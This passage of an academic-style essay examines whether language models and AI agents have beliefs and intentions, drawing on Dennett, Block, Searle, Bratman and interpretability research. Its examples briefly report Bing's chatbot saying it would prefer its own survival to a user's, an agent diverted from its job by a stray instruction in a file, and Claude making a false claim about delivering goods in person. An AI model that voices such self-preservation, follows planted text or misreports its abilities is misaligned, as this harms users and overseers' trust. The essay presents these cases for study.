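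*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a different condition, that an intentional explanation should unify behaviour that otherwise has no unity. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single physiological mechanism produces all of that behaviour and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food therefore groups the behaviour in a way that physiology doesn't. A single mechanism produces everything the thermostat does, so saying that it wants something doesn't unify its behaviour any further.

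This seems like a better test than complexity, and it applies to politicians too. If a politician only repeats lines that got applause, a rule about applause accounts for everything he does. But if he also starts feuds, sacks officials on live television and turns up at boxing matches, and these have nothing in common except that they attract attention, then saying that he wants attention helps explain his behaviour.

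### Irrational people and rival interpretations

The intentional stance assumes rationality, so irrational behaviour is an obvious problem for it. Dennett observes that when a prediction about someone fails, we first revise the information or priorities we attributed to him, supposing perhaps that he didn't hear or doesn't speak English, and only later question his rationality. This is usually sensible, but someone who does it without limit can explain anything, as commentators do when they find a deeper strategy behind every blunder. The stance then doesn't help to narrow down what someone will do, because the observer chooses the explanation after seeing the action.

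Sometimes even an honest interpreter can't tell from a person's behaviour what they believe. A man might insist that his business is sound while quietly moving his savings out of it. Dennett thinks that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, much as there is no correct wiring diagram for a partly melted amplifier. A stronger realist would say that the man definitely believes one thing or the other, but that we can't find out which by using the intentional stance.

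Two interpretations may also predict equally well. Suppose one friend predicts what Sam buys by assuming that he wants to save money, and another by assuming that he wants to look thrifty. If they see only what he buys in company, their predictions will be about equally accurate. Seeing what he buys alone would help, because the two assumptions lead to different predictions there. But Dennett accepts that two interpretations could tie as the best possible, and he would then say that both patterns are really there. He expects such ties to make almost no practical difference with people, who are the most complex intentional systems we know. They may matter more for a chatbot that produces only text, since "it believes this" and "it is playing a character who believes this" could lead to the same predictions over a very wide range of conversations.

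In other cases the design stance predicts better. Dennett says that a few people are so unpredictable from the intentional stance that others give it up and rely on what they have learned about the person's patterns of response. His example is an asylum attendant managing a patient who compulsively resists every suggestion. Leslie's model of Trump is a design-stance model because it lists which events set off which reactions. Such a model doesn't imply that the person is ill. Justifying it would require showing that the rules predict better than "he wants attention" or "he wants to win" on the same occasions, and the writers who compare Trump to a machine haven't shown this.

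The comparison also has to be made at a suitable level of detail. Dennett admits that we can't use the intentional stance to predict the exact words of a politician's speech. We may still use it to predict with confidence that he will side with the unions against his own party. Even if a speaker improvises every sentence, we could predict whom he will attack and what he will ask for.

### Training as the designer

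In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) defend taking the intentional stance towards language models on practical grounds. Saying that a model "confuses" two things, or "expects" a certain kind of input, helps people explain its errors and phrase their next request. In their view, whether to attribute mental states to a model depends on how useful that is and not on whether the model actually has them, which is closer to Dennett's position in 1971 than in 1981. They add that scientists may reasonably want more than useful predictions, such as an account of mental states in machines that fits what neuroscientists have found about mental states in brains.

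How useful the intentional stance is depends on the alternatives, though, and the design stance is a better alternative than tracing a network's weights. We can apply it to a language model even though developers don't write the model's behaviour line by line. Training keeps the weights that do well on some measure, so we can treat the training process as the designer. Dennett's account allows for this, since he applies the design stance to hearts and kidneys. We can also use it to predict what a program that labels photographs will do, without attributing beliefs to the program. Training shaped it to sort pictures into categories, so it will probably sort the next picture correctly if that picture resembles the ones it trained on.

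This approach predicts some failures that the intentional stance would miss. Lederman and Mahowald point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that a model might do well on a logic test by picking up accidental correlations in its training data. Someone who thinks the model has grasped the logic won't expect it to struggle when those correlations are gone, but someone who asks what training rewarded will.

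Lederman and Mahowald think that the intentional stance still does well enough overall. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (how wide a range of circumstances it covers) and its tractability (how easily we can derive predictions from it). Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask for a list of Lu's features. Its answer might be that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Deriving this answer from the weights would be impractical, but we can predict it easily from "the model believes that Lu is a French history professor". The stance can also remain useful when the model makes some errors. If the model makes up a job for Lu at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if a model gave wildly inconsistent answers to every question, an interpretationist would deny that it had beliefs.

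The comparison with weights is a bit unfair, because the rival explanation, that training made the model write what usually follows a description like this, predicts the office hours and the French just as easily. To test between the two explanations, we need Lu to be unusual. Suppose the prompt includes the detail that Lu never learned French and works from translations. The model will leave French off the list if it uses that information, but not if it falls back on typical professors. A defender of the training explanation can reply that training also rewards keeping track of such details, because most texts are consistent. That's true, but to predict the answer, the defender now has to work out what follows from the prompt's description of Lu, which is pretty much how one applies the intentional stance.

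The same is true of AI agents. If an agent has to update a report and an old note gives the wrong folder for the file, knowing that training made it complete tasks lets us predict that it will look for the file, but not where it will look first. If we say it believes the file is in the folder named in the note, we can predict both. The two stances are compatible, just as a mouse designed by evolution can still want cheese. Training seems to be the better guide to a system's strange failures, and attributed beliefs to what it will do next in a particular situation.

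### A name that nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald's second argument is about language. They consider the view, based on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's work, that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press, and add the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because its author did, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this view can even explain how a model's new sentences have meaning. The words inherit their meanings from the training data, and the model combines them intelligibly because the data were intelligible.

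New names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald had GPT-4 invent a new name for a real historical figure and give some facts about the person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the model did the task properly, nobody in the training data had called him that. In their second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. The parts didn't exist until the model drew them, so no earlier use of the names could have referred to them.

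Perhaps the new names get their reference from a person. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rated the model's answers during training, but they expect that models without such training could do the task well enough. The developers are another possibility, since a thermometer can, thanks to its maker's general intention, indicate a temperature that nobody has thought about. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if the new names referred in one case and not in the other. The user's intentions don't seem necessary either, because the prompt might have come from a program that strings words together at random. Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising option, but they worry that on this view too many things would count as meaningful. If a frog evolved a croak that sounded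 like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be saying anything.

According to a standard theory from Kripke, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. If language models have intentions, that would explain how they can introduce new names. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that such names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, in the undemanding sense in which many philosophers think spiders and fish have them. They do not claim that models are conscious. They also have some sympathy for the alternative view that "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anyone.

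Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from a similar premise but reason in the opposite direction. They argue that models have no intentions, so their words have no meaning. Choosing between the arguments means deciding whether it is more obvious that the new names refer or that the model lacks intentions. "Marion Starlight" isn't an ideal example, because the description alone would lead a reader to Robespierre even if the name didn't refer to him. It's also unclear whether the model had settled on Robespierre when it first produced the name. It might have begun with an unspecified revolutionary and added details until only he fitted. The picture is a better example, because the drawing already exists when the model names its parts. Still, intending to use a word for a thing is much less than having a plan.

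### Evidence of agency or the definition of it

For Dennett, a system is an agent by definition if we can usefully and extensively predict it by treating it as one. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's method but treats the success of the explanation, and especially our inability to do without it, as evidence that the system is an agent. He compares this to a driving licence, which is evidence that you can drive but isn't what being able to drive consists in. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but gravity isn't the same thing as its usefulness to them.

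This matters when appearances mislead. On Dennett's definition, any system that passed every test of prediction would be an agent. On List's view, it might still not be one, just as someone with a licence may turn out to be unable to drive. For List, passing the tests is evidence that the system acts on representations of how things are and how they should be.

List is also stricter about simple machines. He wouldn't count a thermostat or a chess computer as an agent that makes choices, because we can explain them equally well without mentioning choice. We can describe the chess computer, for instance, as a deterministic system with a function that takes each position to the next. This argument is convincing for the thermostat but less so for a strong chess program. Nobody can use that function to predict a move without running the program, and List himself is willing to attribute agency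 to an AI system that is too complex to explain any other way in practice. He also concedes in a footnote that if we need to know what the program is maximising to define the function, we may not have removed choice from the explanation.

Being an agent is the first of List's three conditions for free will. The agent must also have alternatives to choose from, and its own mental states must make the difference to what it does. List gives a two-part test for whether a mental state makes the difference to an action:

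1. If the person did not have the mental state, she would not perform the action.
2. If she had the mental state in other similar circumstances, she would also perform the action.

Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. She wouldn't have raised it without that intention, and she would still have raised it if she had the same intention but were sitting in a different chair. The exact state of her brain doesn't meet the first of these conditions, because if a few neurons had fired differently, she would still have intended to vote yes and raised her arm. An intention can therefore explain an action better than the neural details do, even though neurons carry it out.

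The test works the same way for an AI agent. Suppose an agent books the cheapest flight, and researchers find an internal state that seems to represent low cost as its goal. They could change the state to represent a short journey instead and see whether the agent books a different flight. They could also leave the state alone, change the dates and see whether the agent still books the cheapest flight. If both happen, the booking depends on the goal, and the goal explains it better than a list of every number in the network would.

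However, passing the test isn't enough to make an action intentional. In Davidson's example, a climber's desire unnerves him so that he loses his grip. The desire probably passes both parts of the test, but he didn't let go intentionally, because it never guided what his hands did.

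## The view that intentions must be real inner states

Like List, representationalists think that successful prediction is only evidence of a mind. In their view, an intention is an inner state that carries content and causes behaviour, so a system without such a state has no intentions, however well we can predict its behaviour by pretending that it has them.

### Block's conversation machine

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He was criticising the idea behind the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

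Block first makes that idea as strong as he can. The test's judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitates a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If you type that your father is afraid of everybody, it may ask what else comes to mind when you think of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removes the judge and considers the view that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. He thinks this view survives the usual objections to behaviourism. A perfect actor could show every sign of pain without feeling any, but it's hard to see how something unintelligent could perfectly pretend to be intelligent.

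His machine is supposed to do that. Programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks all make sense. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three remarks, and so on. Its replies are always sensible, but it never works anything out. Block concludes that the machine isn't intelligent and that the intelligence in the conversation is the programmers'.

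The same goes for intentions. Suppose someone asks the machine to help plan a surprise party. After five minutes it suggests hiding the guests in the garage, and after forty it warns that somebody should move the car out first. No state of the machine represents hiding guests in a garage and causes the later warning, even though the exchange looks like planning. The warning appears because the programmers kept only coherent conversations.

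Block accepts that a thinker need not be like a human inside. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles from ours, and he thinks they would obviously be intelligent. He rules out the machine because it only looks things up.

Interpretationists reply that nobody could build the table. Suppose each word in a conversation leaves only ten sensible choices for the next. Even a 100-word conversation could then go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that converses well for an hour must therefore produce its replies without such a table, most obviously by keeping track of what the conversation is about. Block can answer that the machine only needs to be possible in principle, because interpretationism is a claim about what it is to have a mind.

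Both sides seem to be right. The machine is a serious problem for Dennett's claim that being reliably predictable is all there is to being a believer. But it gives us little reason to doubt that something we are likely to meet has a mind if it behaves as though it does, since such behaviour can still be good evidence of the right sort of inner workings.

Language models aren't literally Block's machine. Millière and Buckner point out that the models memorise some passages word for word, but that they can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A more careful sceptic says that models succeed only on tasks close to their training examples, and can point to cases where a small change of wording makes a model fail.

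An experiment by Nanda and colleagues suggests that a network can start out rather like Block's table and then change. They trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which nine plus five is two. At first it memorised the answers, so it got every training sum right but did badly on new ones. After much more training, it had learned a general method, which places the numbers around a circle and adds them there, and had lost the parts that did the memorising. It answered every training sum correctly at both stages, so testing it only on those sums would not have revealed the change.

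### Original and borrowed meaning

John Searle's objection would apply to the network that learned a method as well as to the one that memorised. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese characters with others. People outside take his answers for a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and leave the room, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

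Searle distinguished original meaning from borrowed meaning. The word "eggs" on a shopping list is about eggs because the person who wrote it uses the word that way, whereas the shopper's intention to buy eggs is about eggs whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle thought that the states of a computer are like the list. If so, researchers who found a "buy eggs" state inside an AI agent wouldn't have found an intention, because the state would be about eggs only because engineers and users interpret it that way.

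Dennett replies that human meaning isn't original in this sense either. He describes an American vending machine that enters a certain state when it accepts a quarter. Someone ships it to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, sets off the same state. At first, the machine seems to be mistaking balboas for quarters. Once its new owners keep it because it accepts balboas, that state signals a balboa, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks that brain states likewise get their meaning from the jobs that natural selection gave them, so human meaning is also borrowed from a process that has no mind.

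Many people can't accept Dennett's view because it seems obvious to them that their own thoughts are about things. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that any particular state of a computer means something. His reply removes one reason for denying that machines have intentions, but we still need an account of what gives any state its content.

### What would count as an intention inside

Suppose our speaker decides on Tuesday to open Friday's talk with the airport joke. Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that this requires her to be in a state that is about telling the joke. The state has to last until Friday, even while she sleeps or thinks about something else. It has to combine with her other states, so that when she learns that the projector is broken, she prints the photograph. It also has to cause her to tell the joke, and not through the kind of accident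 that loosened the climber's grip.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein first address representational content. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them.

One condition is that the state carries information about what it represents. Researchers test this with a probe, a second and usually simpler program that predicts some fact from the network's internal activity alone. Probes of Othello-GPT, the network trained on transcripts of the board game, predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe might extract the list of moves from the network's activity and reconstruct a board that the network itself never uses.

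For this reason, the second condition is that the state affects what the system does. After "I ate these", a language model is likely to predict "apples". If researchers change its internal state for "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using that state. Similar edits to Othello-GPT's internal state changed the moves it predicted.

A third condition is that the state takes part in reasoning that makes sense to us. The evidence for this is more mixed. Researchers trained Othello-GPT on games from three of the four possible openings, and it did equally well on games from the fourth, which suggests that it had learned something general about the board. But Goldstein and Levinstein note evidence that it relies partly on a collection of separate rules of thumb, and that other models can pass tests even when their internal representation of a task is not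 fully coherent.

The relations among a system's states should also mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Researchers gave GPT-3, an early text-only model, small grids of numbers with labels for north and east only, and it could then label south and west. Finally, a selection process should have kept the states because they were informative. Goldstein and Levinstein think training is such a process, which would give a network's states functions much as Dennett's vending machine acquires one.

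### Why representation isn't enough

A map can represent a coastline without having any desires. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask separately whether language models have robust dispositions to act, and they find the evidence inconclusive.

They aren't troubled that a chatbot only produces text, since a person who did nothing but type all their life could clearly have beliefs and desires. They find some signs of planning in games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played the other role. This could mean it had learned to consider the other player's position, though a later version's offers didn't change.

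Coding agents are better evidence. They break a large job into parts, run tests, and try something else when a part fails. Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution:

- Users supply the agent's goals.
- Each session starts afresh, so the agent builds up no lasting set of beliefs.
- Training, standing instructions and the user's request all pull on its behaviour, perhaps without any clear order of priority.

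The first reason seems weak, because employees get many of their goals from an employer and still form intentions to meet them. The second matters less for agents that keep notes between sessions, and even a person who forgot everything overnight could intend to finish a job by the evening. The third is more serious, because if an agent's behaviour results from several competing influences, we may be able to predict each step without finding one goal that the steps serve.

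Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability may be the most serious threat to attributing intentions to AI systems, because slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest that each session might involve a different agent, so that one wants to beat you at chess and another wants to write you a poem. Or all the sessions might share a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case some of the inconsistent answers could be lies. The second suggestion needs independent support, as does the claim that a politician has a secret plan, because almost any answer could please some user.

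Representationalists will probably have an easier time than interpretationists settling whether AI systems have intentions, because researchers can record and alter every number inside a language model, which nobody can do with a brain.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this access to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line comparing the man's hunger to that of "a starving rabbit". A model that produces one word at a time could improvise such a line, and the researchers expected to find that it did. An improvising model would start the line and, on reaching the end, choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

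A neuron in a network typically has several unrelated functions, which makes networks hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute, made of 30 million "features", for part of the model. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as the word "rabbit". The researchers traced how the features influenced one another, then tested the resulting explanation by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

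The researchers found that the model had candidates for the last word before it began the second line. At the line break, features for words that rhyme with "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later helped produce the final word. When the researchers suppressed both candidates at the line break and added a feature for "green", the likely final word changed. The same intervention at any other point had no effect. In Anthropic's shorter account of the work, removing "rabbit" led the model to write a line ending in "habit", while adding "green" produced a line that ended in "green" and made sense but no longer rhymed. The model wrote a line that led up to the new word, rather than just adding the word to the old line.

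This is a small version of what representationalists ask for. The state is about a particular word, exists before the line is written, works together with the need to make sense, and causes the result. Anyone who says that a model trained to predict the next word can't settle on anything beyond that word has to explain this finding.

It is less clear how often models do this. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their features may have missed the plan. They also say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

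*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition, under which a state counts as a plan only if it helps cause both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In some models, removing the feature for "accountant" changes the output. Models often identified a rhyme ahead of time when writing couplets, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. The researchers could bring out more planning by steering a model towards a chosen word, and larger models then planned more. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several models and finds planning circuits that parallel those in Haiku, so the original result doesn't seem peculiar to one model, though the plans are generally short.

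It's also possible that the "rabbit" state is a forecast rather than an intention. Anscombe imagined a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man buys margarine but both lists say butter, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote. During training, the model was in the detective's position, because it had to predict how other people's lines would end. When the model writes its own line, its forecast may come true simply because the forecast influences the words.

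Researchers could try to tell whether the state works like the shopper's list or the detective's record by inserting a few words halfway through the line that make "rabbit" an awkward ending. If it works like the list, the model's next words should steer the line back towards "rabbit". If it works like the record, the model should just switch to whatever ending has become more likely. The test wouldn't be perfect, since a sensible poet who intended to end on "rabbit" would also give up on it eventually.

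### Reading attitudes off a model

In 2025 David Chalmers proposed that researchers should try to find whole attitudes inside AI systems, such as believing that a file is in the archive or wanting to finish a report. He calls this propositional interpretability. One of its aims is a "thought log", a running record of what a system believes and wants. A "rabbit" feature shows only what the model's state concerns, not whether the model expects a line ending in "rabbit", wants one or is only considering it. We can't simply ask the model either, although *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that some models can sometimes identify a concept that researchers have injected into their activity.

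Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that we can't tell which attitude an inner state is without studying behaviour in a wide range of situations. They use Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means being prepared to act on it for some purpose. A barrister, for example, may accept in court that her client is not a burglar without believing it. Whether she believes it or only accepts it, an inner state with that content would influence what she says in court and fit with the rest of her argument. Her behaviour outside court, such as whether she would let the client look after her house, would show which attitude she has.

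A probe that has learned to separate true sentences from false ones won't detect the difference between belief and acceptance. It may not even track truth, because most of the true sentences would also fit a label such as "widely believed by experts". One early probe worked on affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones. Later studies have found more general signs of truth and falsity in large models, but Friedman and Duede think these still don't distinguish belief from acceptance.

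They borrow another example from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field around their bodies. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They did not realise until they watched the fish hunt that such signals come mostly from other fish, while prey produces much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

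This is a convincing case for using behaviour to interpret what is inside. But Friedman and Duede also suggest that scientists can answer many of the most pressing questions about language models from behaviour alone, largely setting aside whether the models have mental states. The clock-arithmetic network is a reason to doubt this. Someone who knew that the network had memorised its answers could have predicted that it would fail on new sums before anyone had tried any. Knowing about a system's inner states therefore helps us to predict its behaviour in situations that we haven't tested.

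### Bratman's conditions as a checklist

Bratman's theory, on which intentions are parts of plans that guide further thought and action, gives researchers something more definite to look for. Friedman and Duede describe how the philosopher Iwan Williams drew five properties of intentions from this tradition and checked two kinds of inner state against them, features like "rabbit" and "function vectors". A function vector represents a task and causes the model to carry it out. For example, if a prompt contains a few pairs of opposites, such as hot and cold or big and small, the model forms a function vector for the task of giving opposites.

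Williams found that these states can have abstract content, can concern something at least ten tokens ahead, and plausibly have the function of making the output match them. They are less like intentions in how firmly they commit the model and how well they fit into a wider system of plans. For instance, a model that has settled on "hat" as its rhyme may write a line that would suit "cat" just as well, and "cat" continues to influence the words it writes. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

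Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B. Someone driving to catch a flight might take the road that passes the railway station in case the airline cancels, but still be committed to flying. That's true, but she takes that road only because the airline might cancel. The influence of "cat", however, might only be left over from the choice between "cat" and "hat". If it were a fallback, it should grow stronger when something makes "hat" less likely to work.

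How well a system meets Bratman's conditions also depends on how much time it has to act. A chatbot that writes one couplet has less time to meet them than an AI agent that spends a night moving a shop's website to a new payment system.

| What an intention should do | Chatbot writing a couplet | Agent working overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Settle a question in advance | Sometimes: it has a rhyme before it starts the line | Yes, if it picks a payment system and stops comparing |
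| Prompt a search for means | A little: earlier words prepare for the last one | Often: it divides up the job and repairs what fails |
| Rule out conflicting options | Weakly: rival rhymes keep some influence | Depends on whether it rejects shortcuts that would spoil a later step |
| Resist reconsideration, within limits | Hard to tell, because the reply is so short | Depends on whether it ignores small snags and responds to serious ones |

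Suppose that at ten in the evening the agent decides to keep the shop's old customer database. At midnight it finds a shortcut that would require replacing the database, and passes it over. At two it discovers that the old database can't record refunds, so it reopens the decision. This behavior would be good evidence of an intention in Bratman's sense. If the agent instead took the shortcut without noticing the conflict, its earlier decision wasn't functioning as an intention. If it ignored the refund problem, it would be more like the speaker who tells her airport joke after a plane crash.

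Goldstein and Levinstein note that coding agents often write out a plan as a list and then follow it. A representationalist who agrees with Searle may object that such a list has meaning only because people give it meaning. But Chalmers and Andy Clark argued that if a man with a failing memory always consults his notebook, the notebook can serve as his memory. By the same reasoning, a written plan could be part of what makes an agent's behaviour intentional, if it actually guides the agent.

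Researchers could check this by changing the list while the agent is working. If they change "keep the old database" to "replace it" and the agent starts replacing the database, the list is guiding the agent. If the agent continues as before, it may be relying on the rest of its transcript, or it may have written the list because a competent programmer would be expected to write one like it.

An agent can follow its list without being committed to the job. Suppose it opens an old file containing the sentence "Forget the payments and redesign the logo." The agent should change its plan if the shop's owner tells it to, but not because of a stray sentence in a file. If it starts on the logo, that supports the worry about competing influences, because its commitment to the payment system lasted only until it read something else.

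## Views between full attribution and denial

Several philosophers think it makes sense to talk about what an AI system intends, but they either deny that such talk is literally true or limit how much it attributes to the system. They have developed comparisons like that between an AI agent and an actor. An agent that abandons a payment system after reading one stray sentence about a logo, for example, looks less like a worker with a goal than like an actor who has picked up a different script.

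### Make-believe

Hattangadi and Schoubye think that a language model's words are literally meaningless, and that readers learn from them by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. Mallory (2023) had already developed a similar view in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. If you ask Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and get "Ouagadougou", you learn something. Mallory says we learn this way by playing a game of make-believe in which a character answers our question.

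Mallory takes the idea from the philosopher Kendall Walton. Games of make-believe often use props, such as a doll, whose real features settle what the players should imagine. We can learn about the world from some of these games. Someone who says that Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to imagine a boot, but also tells us where a real town is. Mallory thinks we treat a pocket calculator in much the same way. It doesn't know arithmetic, but we read its display as an answer, which we can rely on because it matches the correct sum.

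This gives a kinder account of Weizenbaum's secretary, who wanted privacy while using his program that imitated a psychiatrist. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded. Mallory points out that if she had really taken the program for a person, she would probably have worried about switching the computer off at night. He thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, and she didn't want a colleague watching.

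Dennett came to think it literally true that a chess computer wants to win. For Mallory, "Siri says that the film is on at eight" is useful but false outside a game of make-believe. But his theory is only about words. He treats whether a network contains representations as a separate question, and limits his claims to the chatbots that existed when he wrote.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) object in *Going Whole Hog* that users don't seem to be pretending. When asked whether Claude really answered their question, users say it did. People who are pretending can also change the rules. If a stick breaks in a children's sword fight, the children can decide that the sword has broken or carry on as though it were whole. But no user decides that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will count as a question about Hitchcock films.

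The point about rules isn't very strong, because a game that is meant to inform people has to keep its rules fixed. If the game treats Italy as a boot, for example, players can't move Crotone to the heel. The point about sincerity is more serious. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded, so the survey doesn't refute him, but it suggests that make-believe is a poor description of what many users are doing. Even sincere users, though, could be wrong about whether a chatbot has intentions.

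### Characters and the models behind them

Another view is that the machine does the pretending, so to speak. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) point out in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that if a text begins by describing a helpful assistant, a language model will probably continue it with what such an assistant would write. They call the model, together with the procedure that draws words from it, a "simulator", and the characters it produces "simulacra". They write that a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none of its own, "not even simulated versions".

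In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Shanahan and colleagues don't think anything in the system feared for its life. The training data contain many descriptions of people who want to survive and many stories about computers that turn on their makers, and the model continued the conversation along those lines.

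Shanahan and colleagues add that a model doesn't settle on one character. Suppose you play twenty questions with a chatbot and it has to think of an object. Its answers will be consistent, and when you give up it will name an object that fits them all. But if you regenerate that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which wouldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start. They note that a chatbot could easily avoid this by recording its object in a hidden monologue, and models that write out their reasoning before they answer can record it there. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes settled on a rhyme even without writing anything down, so a failure to commit isn't inherent to language models.

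Dennett attributes a goal to any system whose behavior the goal helps us predict. Shanahan and colleagues also ask whose goal it is, and they assign it to the character the system is playing. They can still predict much of the system's behavior. If a chatbot is making something up, its answer will vary when the user regenerates it. If it is playing an honest character whose information is out of date, it will keep giving the same wrong answer. If it is playing a dishonest car dealer, it will change its story to suit the customer, lying about the car's age to someone who doesn't know it and about the mileage to someone else. Dennett could use the same tests, because none of them depends on whether the intentions belong to a character.

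The obvious objection is that a role needs an actor. As Shevlin points out, a character on stage sounds angry because a real person intends to portray anger. Cappelen and Dever add that playing the part of someone who answers questions takes more beliefs and intentions than simply answering them. This is a good objection to the word "role-play" but a weaker one to "simulation", since a computer model of a storm doesn't intend to produce one.

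Shevlin suggests that the Surrealists' game of exquisite corpse is a better comparison for the defender. Each player adds to a story or drawing after seeing only a fragment of what came before, and the result usually makes some sense although nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison fits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, better than current assistants, which keep a stable personality, take in new information and cooperate with other systems. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models before any further training, and they say such training may start to break down the distinction between simulator and character.

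### The chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, adopts Dennett's theory and asks which beliefs and desires the theory would lead us to attribute to a chatbot. He asked ChatGPT where Balzac got married, and its answer was Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Its later replies were that Balzac wasn't in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wanted to see the town where he married should go there. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these replies only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. In another trial its answer was Paris, so the belief wasn't very stable.

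Frankish finds desires harder to attribute. Dennett's procedure attributes to a system the desires it ought to have, and Frankish can't see what need a language model would meet by informing or advising anyone. It doesn't have to feed itself, reproduce or get along with others. He therefore attributes just one basic desire to it, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text and has to produce a reply that is cooperative by human standards, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On his account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it believed that this was a good move in the game, and it wasn't trying to tell him anything.

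Frankish agrees with Dennett about what it is to have a desire but disagrees with people who would use Dennett's theory to attribute many desires to chatbots. His appeal to needs would also rule out desires in a chess computer, which has no needs, yet he says that it wants to play chess. His stronger argument is that we shouldn't attribute more than we need for prediction, and "it wants to inform me" doesn't help us predict anything in a chat that we couldn't predict from "it wants to play the chat game".

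Frankish then has to explain why people aren't just playing the chat game too. He answers that what people say is connected to a vast range of other things they do, which we can't predict without attributing more desires to them. That seems right, but it is also a reason to attribute more desires to AI agents. Frankish says in a footnote that no move in his game leads to non-linguistic action, but an agent's tools provide such moves. If an agent reports that a shop's database can't record refunds and then spends two hours fixing it, we could predict both the report and the repair by assuming that it wants refunds to work.

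### Undemanding attributions

Shevlin proposes that we treat language models as "minimal cognitive agents", which have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He calls nausea a "deep" mental concept because nothing counts as nausea without a particular kind of bodily process. Belief is fairly "shallow" because we attribute it from stable patterns in behaviour. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against livestock farming, we say she believes that eating meat is wrong, whatever is going on in her brain.

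It doesn't follow that we should believe whatever a model says about itself. Anthropic once put a version of Claude in charge of a vending machine in its offices, and Claude announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It couldn't have done so, because it had no body.

Shevlin also thinks a state can be more or less like a belief. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they tend not to work out who arranged this or why. Some philosophers place the delusion halfway between belief and imagination. Shevlin suggests comparing such states along several dimensions, including how they respond to evidence, how freely they enter into reasoning and how much feeling they carry. Something a chatbot learned from a user might enter freely into its reasoning but involve no feeling and disappear when the conversation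 ended.

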